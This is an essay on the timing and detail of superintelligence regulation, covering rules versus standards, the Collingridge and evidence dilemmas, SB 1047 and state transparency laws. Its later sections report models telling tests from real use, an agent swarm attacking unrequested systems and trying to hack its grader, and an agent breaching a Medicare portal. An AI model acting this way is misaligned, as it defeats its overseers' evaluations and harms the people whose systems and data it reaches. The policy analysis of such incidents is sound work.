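# How early, and in how much detail, to write rules for AI systems that surpass humans across most tasks

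## What has to be decided, when, and in how much detail

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks. Governments and AI companies disagree about how to govern such systems, and much of the disagreement is about when to write the rules. Some people want binding rules before anyone builds a superintelligence. Others expect rules written in advance to miss the real dangers, and would rather wait until they can see what they are regulating.

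Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A scientist who signed a 2025 call to stop superintelligence research described it in Asia Times as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that did most desk work better than most professionals, but worse than the best of them, might count as superintelligent on a loose reading, though it would not meet the second definition. Statutes and bills use still other thresholds, which affects whether a law covers the systems its drafters had in mind.

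OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, treats superintelligence as something still to prepare for and calls for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) already described systems that outperform the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions. In September 2026, the company published an account of how far it had automated its own AI research. Taken to its limit, such automation would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. OpenAI conceded in the same post that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely, as Fortune (2026) reported. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in India that early forms of superintelligence could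 emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. The company was raising money at the time. If Altman is roughly right, the time for writing rules early ends around 2028.

### Timing and detail are separate choices

"Should governments regulate superintelligence now?" combines two questions, when to act and how much detail to fix at that point. Early specification means setting detailed, binding requirements before the systems they cover exist. Deferral means leaving the detailed requirements until capabilities and risks are clearer. A government can combine deferral with preparation, meaning early work that sets no detailed rules, such as building expertise, testing capacity, reporting channels and legal powers.

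| | Detailed | General |
|---|---|---|
| Early (before superintelligence exists) | The 2023 US executive order's duty to report on models trained with more than a stated amount of computation | The EU AI Act's duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Late (once it exists) | A rule that developers must run one named test for dangerous capabilities, written after regulators have seen which tests work | A court applying the ordinary duty of care to a developer after an accident |

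The bottom row is hypothetical, but the top row shows two real measures. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites both. The American order applied to systems more advanced than any that existed when President Biden signed it. Its trigger, the measurable condition that brings a requirement into force, was a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Developers had to report models above that threshold, and nobody had to judge whether a model was dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European duty would cover a superintelligent model too, but its wording leaves open what counts as adequate mitigation.

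Britain took a third approach in 2023, setting up a task force that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. This early action was purely preparation, since it required nothing of any company. The argument for preparing early rests on lead time, the time between deciding that a measure is needed and having it work. A regulator cannot enforce even a well-drafted testing rule without staff who can test models, and hiring them takes a while.

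A government can also move across the grid over time. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles, closely monitor how developers comply with them, and "urgently" build up regulatory capacity, then shift towards specific rules over time. They accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. They base their recommendation on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators know less than the companies do. They say that anyone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules sooner.

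### Rules and standards

Lawyers have a well-developed theory of how much to settle in advance. A rule specifies beforehand what people must do, as a speed limit does. A standard states a general duty, such as driving with reasonable care, and whoever applies it decides what it requires. Schuett and colleagues call standards "principles". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between the two in terms of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer ahead of time. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey has to work out what the duty means, and so does a court when it judges their conduct.

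Whether a rule is worth its extra drafting cost therefore depends on how often people use the law and how alike the cases are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $2 million more to draft than a standard and saves $1,000 each time somebody has to find out what the law requires. The rule breaks even after 2,000 uses, and over 10,000 similar cases it saves $10 million. Now suppose the 10,000 cases fall into fifty different kinds, each needing its own clause at $2 million. Each clause is used 200 times and saves only $200,000, so a standard is cheaper.

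Kaplow also argues that when people can easily learn what a rule requires before they act, their behaviour is more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content is decided only afterwards.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes how precise a legal command is from when its detail is supplied, so a rule can be crude and a court can give a standard very detailed content. Kaplow measures timing relative to the conduct that the law governs, whereas "early" in the AI debate, and in the table, means before the technology exists. A general duty that a parliament enacts in 2026 is early in the table's sense, but most of its content will be late in Kaplow's sense because it will come after the conduct it governs.

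A rare, novel and severe event puts this analysis under strain, and the three properties do not all pull the same way.

Developers train, test and release models all the time, so a rule about testing would get far more use than a rule about catastrophes. Few companies could build a superintelligence, and a catastrophe might happen once or never. This rarity seems to favour standards for catastrophes, because a detailed rule would have few uses to justify the work of drafting it. Standards may also suit these companies because they can afford lawyers and, as Schuett and colleagues assume, can live with regulatory uncertainty.

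Novelty is a worse problem because it breaks the assumption that lawmakers can buy the information they need. If nobody knows which test would reveal that a superintelligent system is dangerous, lawmakers cannot write the right test into a statute, however much they spend on drafting. Novelty also makes standards harder to apply. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care relies on earlier cases and the practices of a mature industry, and neither would exist for the first superintelligence.

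The possibility of severe harm is a reason not to wait until after an accident to decide what a standard requires. Waiting is tolerable with car crashes because the victim can be compensated and other drivers can learn from the ruling. But if the first serious AI failure is irreversible, there may be no later cases to benefit from a ruling, and liability far larger than a company's assets deters it no more than bankruptcy would. A regulator could avoid this problem by applying the standard to each model before release. The close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend would allow that, but it requires the expertise they assume regulators lack.

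### The Collingridge dilemma

The shortage of information is much older than AI. David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) called it the "dilemma of control", now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

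People learn a technology's effects late, partly because young technologies keep changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the effects only become evident once people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. More study at the laboratory stage therefore helps less than one would hope. Control gets harder as other things come to depend on the technology, because changing it then means changing them too. In his case studies, Collingridge also gives competition, long lead times and scale as reasons why mature technologies are hard to correct.

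Collingridge's book offers a remedy for the dilemma, though people often cite the dilemma as if it proved that regulators always lose. Genus and Stirling complain that the literature on responsible innovation often cites Collingridge but engages little with his arguments. He thought that people make decisions about new technology under ignorance, where nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. He therefore recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out wrong, rather than relying on better forecasts. Genus and Stirling list several ways of doing this. Society can keep a range of technical options open so that it does not depend on one, choose technologies whose performance tolerates error, and manage entrenchment before it sets in. A system of many small units is also easier to change than one with a few huge, specialised plants.

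A useful test for a decision about AI is whether it can be reversed later. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, clearly fails this test because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall the model after its release. A model that runs only on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw. The same reasoning underlies option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can still keep the option of restraining AI while giving up relatively little, if they act soon.

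Fixing errors as they appear works only if somebody notices them and still has the power to act. This limit matters more for superintelligence than for the technologies Collingridge studied. Fortune reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because AI systems might advance beyond humanity's ability to control them. People could then lose the ability to correct mistakes, so a policy that relies on correction cannot assume they will keep it.

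### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma" and makes no policy recommendation about how to resolve it. It is the second in a series that came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

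Collingridge's dilemma concerns technologies that become hard to change once established, and Bengio and colleagues worry that laws can become hard to change too. If an early law is hard to repeal, acting early is not automatically the cautious option, and the law should be judged by whether it can be corrected, just as a machine should.

The report also gives reasons to doubt that waiting will reliably produce the missing evidence. Developers have incentives to withhold important information. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. The evidence is solid for cyberattacks and AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The report judged, from evidence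 up to December 2025, that the systems of the day could not yet pose the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Almost all the risks of superintelligence are among those with thin evidence. Because nobody can observe the harms of a system that does not exist, waiting for evidence may in practice mean waiting until the system is built.

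### An early statement from a developer

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post called *Governance of superintelligence*, which opens by saying it is "a good time to start thinking" about the subject. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Given the possibility of existential risk, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive".

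The post called for the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps through a joint project run by major governments or an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. It predicted that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start on parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The post also described the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe as an open research question.

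They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without regulation such as licences or audits. The risks of 2023's systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, and applying the same standards to weaker models would draw attention away from the systems that worried them.

On the grid, this is early and general. The post gives no figure for the threshold and does not spell out the safety standards. All of OpenAI's products at the time fell below the threshold, and the exemption it seeks has since risen with its products' capabilities. In November 2025 OpenAI asked for minimal additional burdens on AI at "around today's capability levels", which were by then far above those of 2023. For superintelligence, it doubted that "typical regulation" could do much and proposed working closely with the executive agencies of several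 countries. Altman and Brockman now go further and want AI companies to agree on a shared ceiling for the intelligence of such systems, and to raise it only once the necessary safeguards are in place, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Four positions

People who take both dilemmas seriously still end up in different places:

- Lawmakers should hold off on detailed rules for superintelligence, because whatever they write now will probably aim at the wrong risks.
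- Governments should start at once on gathering evidence, through testing and reporting, and should turn it into binding requirements later.
- Developers and states should agree now on if-then commitments: promises that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place or work stops until they are.
- Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ...", in the words of a statement that Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) quotes.

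## The case for waiting before writing detailed rules

Not everyone who wants lawmakers to hold off on detailed rules for superintelligence expects it to be safe or far away. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that superintelligence was at least 80% likely within twenty years, then argued for waiting. The case for waiting rests on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that regulators don't know enough to write well-targeted rules. The second is that early rules favour companies that are already large and are hard to repeal. The third is that delaying a useful technology harms the people who would have used it. The fourth is that existing laws, courts and agencies can deal with harms as they appear.

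### What regulators don't know

The claim about knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that even clever and honest central planners would plan badly, because the facts they need are never all in one place. Millions of people each know a few of those facts, about their own customers, machines and local conditions, and many of the facts go out of date before anyone could report them.

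Ball's version of the argument concerns facts that don't exist yet. Suppose engineers want an AI system that can learn new skills on the job, such as operating a digger it has never seen. They might give it an enormous working memory, in which case Ball thinks governing it would be much like governing today's models. Or they might let the model keep updating its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A rule requiring a thorough test before release does much less for a model that keeps changing after the test than for one that stays fixed. Ball did not know which design would win and did not want the law to be written on the assumption that either would.

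Ball makes an exception for threats that people can define precisely. For example, mathematicians have good reason to think that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so the US government has already set standards for replacements. Ball thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity are fairly close to that case, but that the governance of AI systems as a whole is far from it.

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, criticises legislators in Utah and Washington who want companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI, in some proposals every hour (Frazier 2026, *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*). Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them along with warnings that matter. Many such laws provide little money to find out and have no sunset clause, which would end the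 law on a set date unless lawmakers renewed it. Frazier quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how easy it is "to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology moves fast, though by June 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory testing.

Hayek's argument fits some parts of AI better than others. Knowledge about how AI behaves in hospitals, farms and law offices is scattered. But a handful of companies hold the knowledge about the most capable models, and a reporting duty could move much of it to a regulator. Nobody, including developers, knows how a superintelligent system would behave, so leaving the decision to developers would not make it better informed. That ignorance is a good reason to keep detail out of a statute, but a weak reason not to have one.

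### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest account of why there may be time to wait. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

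"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slow process of people changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection.

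Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a sound basis for policy. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising without limit, but argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People can use audits, monitoring, access limits and automatic shut-offs to stop capable systems from acquiring it, they argue. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

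Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the risk may turn out to be zero, and that research can help show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurement settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment in the meantime, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from.

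For a government that cannot tell which camp is right, they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They say splitting the difference fails, because defending against a superintelligence means concentrating control of AI, while defending against people who misuse ordinary AI means spreading it out. Much of what they propose would help whichever camp is right, including transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical staff in government. This amounts to deferring detailed rules while preparing a lot. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

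They also recommend, more cautiously, measures such as promoting open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They add that governments should stay ready to change course. But releasing an open model is irreversible, so changing course on this measure would come too late.

In 2026 the two authors narrowed their argument from slow adoption. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May, points out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so misuse can arrive quickly. The authors' answer to misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They oppose restricting access because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restriction would delay attackers' access by months at most. To counter biological threats, they would rather screen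 orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They now say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that human institutions set the pace of social change. Their early tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

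The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, disputes nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the pair's theses, including slow diffusion and speed limits on progress. The weak point for the timing of rules is the pair's assumption that risk comes mainly from deployment rather than development. A developer can use a powerful model internally while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy it. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, whom Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, observed that Anthropic had its Mythos model in internal use about a month before the US government knew of it. If the danger from superintelligence begins inside the laboratory, slow adoption outside gives lawmakers no extra time.

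### Incumbents and repeal

Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Frazier worries that expensive or vague safety duties will concentrate power in the firms that already have most of it. Legislators in California and New York tried to prevent this in their recent laws by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier says startups dispute that the exemption spares them, and wants lawmakers to look at what companies actually experience.

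Ball objects that early rules can lock in choices that are hard to reverse. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours, giving open-source AI as an example. If AI companies grow enormously rich, freely available models might be the main check on their power, and a rule written without that knowledge might eliminate those models. He added that open source might also turn out to be terrible. Because he didn't know which was true, he didn't want a law based on either assumption.

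Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued more generally since his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that whoever wants to stop them should carry the burden of proof. This principle allows some early work. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls for "continuous communication, coordination and cooperation" among countries, developers and professional bodies to head off risks as they develop. He objects to central control, whoever exercises it. When the Trump administration restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, he called the move a significant escalation in the "centralization of control over advanced computation", in a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

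The evidence that early rules are hard to undo is mixed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to secure online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly use this history as a warning against overreach, but it also shows that early restrictions can be repealed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted about fifteen months. It had set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests. Just Security points out that the next administration scrapped this tool and then, in 2026, was reacting to the kind of risk it was meant to reveal. In that case the early measure was too easy to repeal. Statutes are much harder to undo than executive orders, and harder still once they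 have created an agency and a compliance industry. Frazier's sunset clauses would deal with much of that problem without delaying the rules.

### What delay costs

Supporters of waiting want lawmakers to count the benefits lost to delay as harms, as when a drug arrives a year late and the patients who needed it that year go without. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In security, a restriction can harm the people it is supposed to protect, because attackers and defenders use the same tools to find software flaws. Automated programs that far exceed unaided human ability to find flaws have been free to download for years, and they became core tools of defence.

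Delay also costs developers money. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that laboratories have only a few months after a model's release before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves them less time to recover their costs. Developers bear most of this loss, but the public also loses to the extent that delay slows later investment or stops people from using something valuable.

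The argument about benefits is strongest for ordinary applications. Frazier separates "Powerful AI", Amodei's term for systems smarter than Nobel laureates across most fields, from what he calls "Boring AI", and wants wide freedom for the boring kind. A rule that applied only to superintelligent systems would leave most of that freedom intact. The argument is also weaker if AI spreads slowly. If hospitals and courts need decades to absorb AI, holding back one frontier model for three months does much less harm than it would if they were ready to use it at release. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that many people see clinical trials, not drug discovery, as the bottleneck in medicine.

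### Whether liability can do the work

Relying on liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, is attractive because a company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows more about how to do so than a regulator. Courts can also apply old principles to new facts without anyone having to predict them.

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds the company's worth. For example, a developer worth $50 billion might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage (the figures are made up). The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $60 million on the precaution. Economists call such a defendant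 "judgment-proof". The gap between the expected harm and the developer's expected loss widens as the possible damage grows. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, similarly concludes that AI builders underinvest in safety because they are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harms they cause.

Lawsuits also need a defendant the court can reach and a chain of causes it can trace. Ball told 80,000 Hours, sarcastically, that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda over a pandemic. He thinks AI companies have a responsibility to mitigate well-known dangers of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about causation and a chilling effect on development among the limits of liability.

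Existing agencies have a better record than courts alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars, where the companies with poor safety practices mostly lost out. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, which then fell behind the more careful Waymo, and Uber sold its unit. But this worked because state officials already required a licence that they could revoke. They had set general rules early and gathered evidence as the cars went out on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue over which harms the products caused and regulators moved slowly. No single agency's existing licence would cover a superintelligence, and some of its harms might be as hard to attribute as those of social media.

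### California's SB 1047

Both sides made these arguments in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage.

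Early drafts would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue developers over poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Critics called this premature, arguing that if no one has established which precautions work, officials would be punishing companies for departing from guesswork.

Anthropic made this case in a July 2024 letter that offered support for the bill if lawmakers amended it. It argued that safety practice for such models was still a matter of research, and it asked for what lawyers call a standard in place of rules. It wanted the state to drop most enforcement that came before any harm, drop the new agency, and hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. The quality of a developer's safety plan would count towards whether it had taken reasonable care.

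Legislators adopted much of this in August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent, though a court could still order a developer to stop a dangerous practice. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

The amendments addressed the objection about knowledge by relying more on liability, which is weakest against the catastrophes the bill was about. The duty to have a safety plan partly made up for this, since a developer would at least have to think about precautions before an accident.

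Ball attacked the bill's first draft the day after it appeared. By the end he saw a plausible case for the bill, but he still thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked defining its scope by computation. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that many opponents with no company to protect thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority by acting on premises they did not share. The bill looks only partly "extraordinary" by the test the pair set out in May 2026. It restricted activity because of anticipated harm, and it burdened toolmakers instead of the people who misuse tools. But it did not meet their remaining criterion, bypassing normal government, because it went through an elected legislature.

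Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Only part of this supports waiting, since the complaint about smaller models would, if anything, justify a wider law.

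Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it absurd to suggest that a bill drafted with leading AI researchers had no empirical basis. He said the veto left companies that are building an extremely powerful technology without any binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary promises rarely work out well for the public.

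A year later Ball thought that little had been lost, because no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a risk that everybody expects to be rare. He had better evidence in the politics of California's next attempt, SB 53, which asked for somewhat less, met far less opposition, and had Ball's support.

### Rules written after a scare

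Within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Ball concluded that superhuman mathematics and programming were near. He told 80,000 Hours that stronger versions of such models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, without any new architecture. He was much less sure how a law should address such systems, and in 2025 he still believed that democratic government is meant to react.

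In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos proved exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, published that May, argues that markets and lawsuits often fail against unlikely but catastrophic risks and that "deliberate regulation is often necessary". He now accepts that some models should not be released to the public as soon as training ends. He proposes that federal agencies write tests that set a limit on flaw-finding ability, never below that of the best open-weight model. In the longer run he wants publicly licensed and supervised private bodies to check developers' safety claims. One reason is that governments collect software flaws for espionage, which gives them a motive to keep the best flaw-finding models to themselves.

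Ball still opposes broad official discretion. In a round-up in Hashim's newsletter, he said he was "fairly confident" that Trump's executive order of June 2026 was a mistake. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his employer now has a stake in how early and in how much detail the rules are written.

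Ball had long feared that a frightening enough demonstration would make policymakers panic. By May he judged that Washington had unintentionally created a licensing system with no legal basis, worse than anything the Biden administration had planned. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) describes companies whose freedom to release a model depends on standards that officials devise in secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that governments prepare now, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures.

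The argument about knowledge applies just as strongly to rules written in a crisis. Officials who rush out a rule in two weeks know no more than officials who wrote one two years earlier, unless someone spent those two years doing research, and they have less time to consult experts. The value of waiting therefore depends on how well governments prepare in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience, and that in May 2026 the US government had yet to take concrete action even on transparency and auditing, where both camps agree. The federal centre that tests frontier models had a budget of less than $10 million, by Ball's account, and the White House had just fired the centre's new director.

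## The case for gathering evidence first and binding later

People who want governments to gather evidence first agree that detailed rules written too early will probably address the wrong problems. They want early laws to make AI companies disclose the missing information, because they don't expect it to emerge otherwise, and they want binding rules to follow as the risks become clearer.

In the usual order, companies first publish how they test their models and what they found. They then report serious incidents to the government, and outsiders check the companies' claims. A public body gets the power to block a dangerous model only after these three steps.

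The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, also recommended a course between regulating in detail and waiting for risk management practices to mature. It urged policymakers to encourage companies to develop these practices quickly and keep revising them. It expected early safety frameworks to be poorly explained, and suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it ever resolves the questions it left open.

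### Why Amodei wanted transparency first

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes the fullest case for this order, explaining why Anthropic had backed transparency laws and why it now wanted more. In 2023 and 2024 the company already thought that future models might help someone make biological weapons, or might misbehave badly enough to threaten humanity, but it did not know what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Amodei concluded that a law written then ran a high risk of creating pointless compliance work while missing the most important dangers.

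Anthropic ran into this problem with its own voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei writes that if a company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort (presumably not a measured figure), while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

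A disclosure law avoids part of this problem, because lawmakers can order a company to publish its safety tests without knowing which tests are right. If the company is running the wrong tests, outside scientists can point that out.

Amodei also gives a political reason for starting with transparency. When AI looked like another consumer app, few policymakers would consider intervening, and transparency felt like "all that was possible". This explains Anthropic's choice, but it doesn't show that transparency should come first where lawmakers are willing to do more.

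Amodei changed the recommendation because of Mythos. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary Anthropic published with the essay, Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei writes that "now the risks are clearly here" and that it is time for binding regulation.

This evidence came from a developer that studied its own model and chose to publicise the results. Amodei does not say that any report filed under a transparency law changed his mind. Another company might have kept such results to itself, which is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose, but not yet evidence that such a duty works.

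Mythos was also evidence about only one kind of risk, cybersecurity. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind, yet he wants binding powers over all of them now. That is reasonable, since nobody should wait for a demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen. But it means he does not hold every risk to the standard of evidence he applied in 2024. Somebody who wanted binding rules in 2024 could fairly ask why a demonstrated danger in cybersecurity should justify binding rules for biology.

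### What the state laws require

Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass three state transparency laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

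Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which is about when early forms of superintelligence will arrive if Altman's forecast is roughly right.

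Anthropic says that California and New York also require system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Anyone can compare a company's system card with its safety framework to see whether it ran the tests it promised. Regulators can compare companies, and a company that drops a test has to explain why the next document omits it.

Published documents are less useful for revealing dangers that a company never looked for. Each developer also writes its own framework, so a company can fully comply with a weak one. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is becoming more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. When a model can do this, even an honest report may contain a misleading result.

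### What incident reports add

Incident reports can reveal some of what the tests miss, because they describe what a model did in practice. One incident in 2026 affected policy within months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work.

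Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. But Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe, and he worried that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He gave two reasons for slowing AI development: this incident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up work on its successors. He linked to an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so OpenAI was not the only source for the account.

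A reporting duty works poorly if it doesn't clearly define what counts as an incident. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the office about a breach in Australia. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian breach occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

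In its *Advanced AI Framework*, the detailed proposal that accompanied Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) lists four kinds of critical incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

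If an agent broke into a health database but injured nobody, the incident might not meet any of these definitions. That would be unfortunate, because near misses let regulators learn about risks before serious harm occurs.

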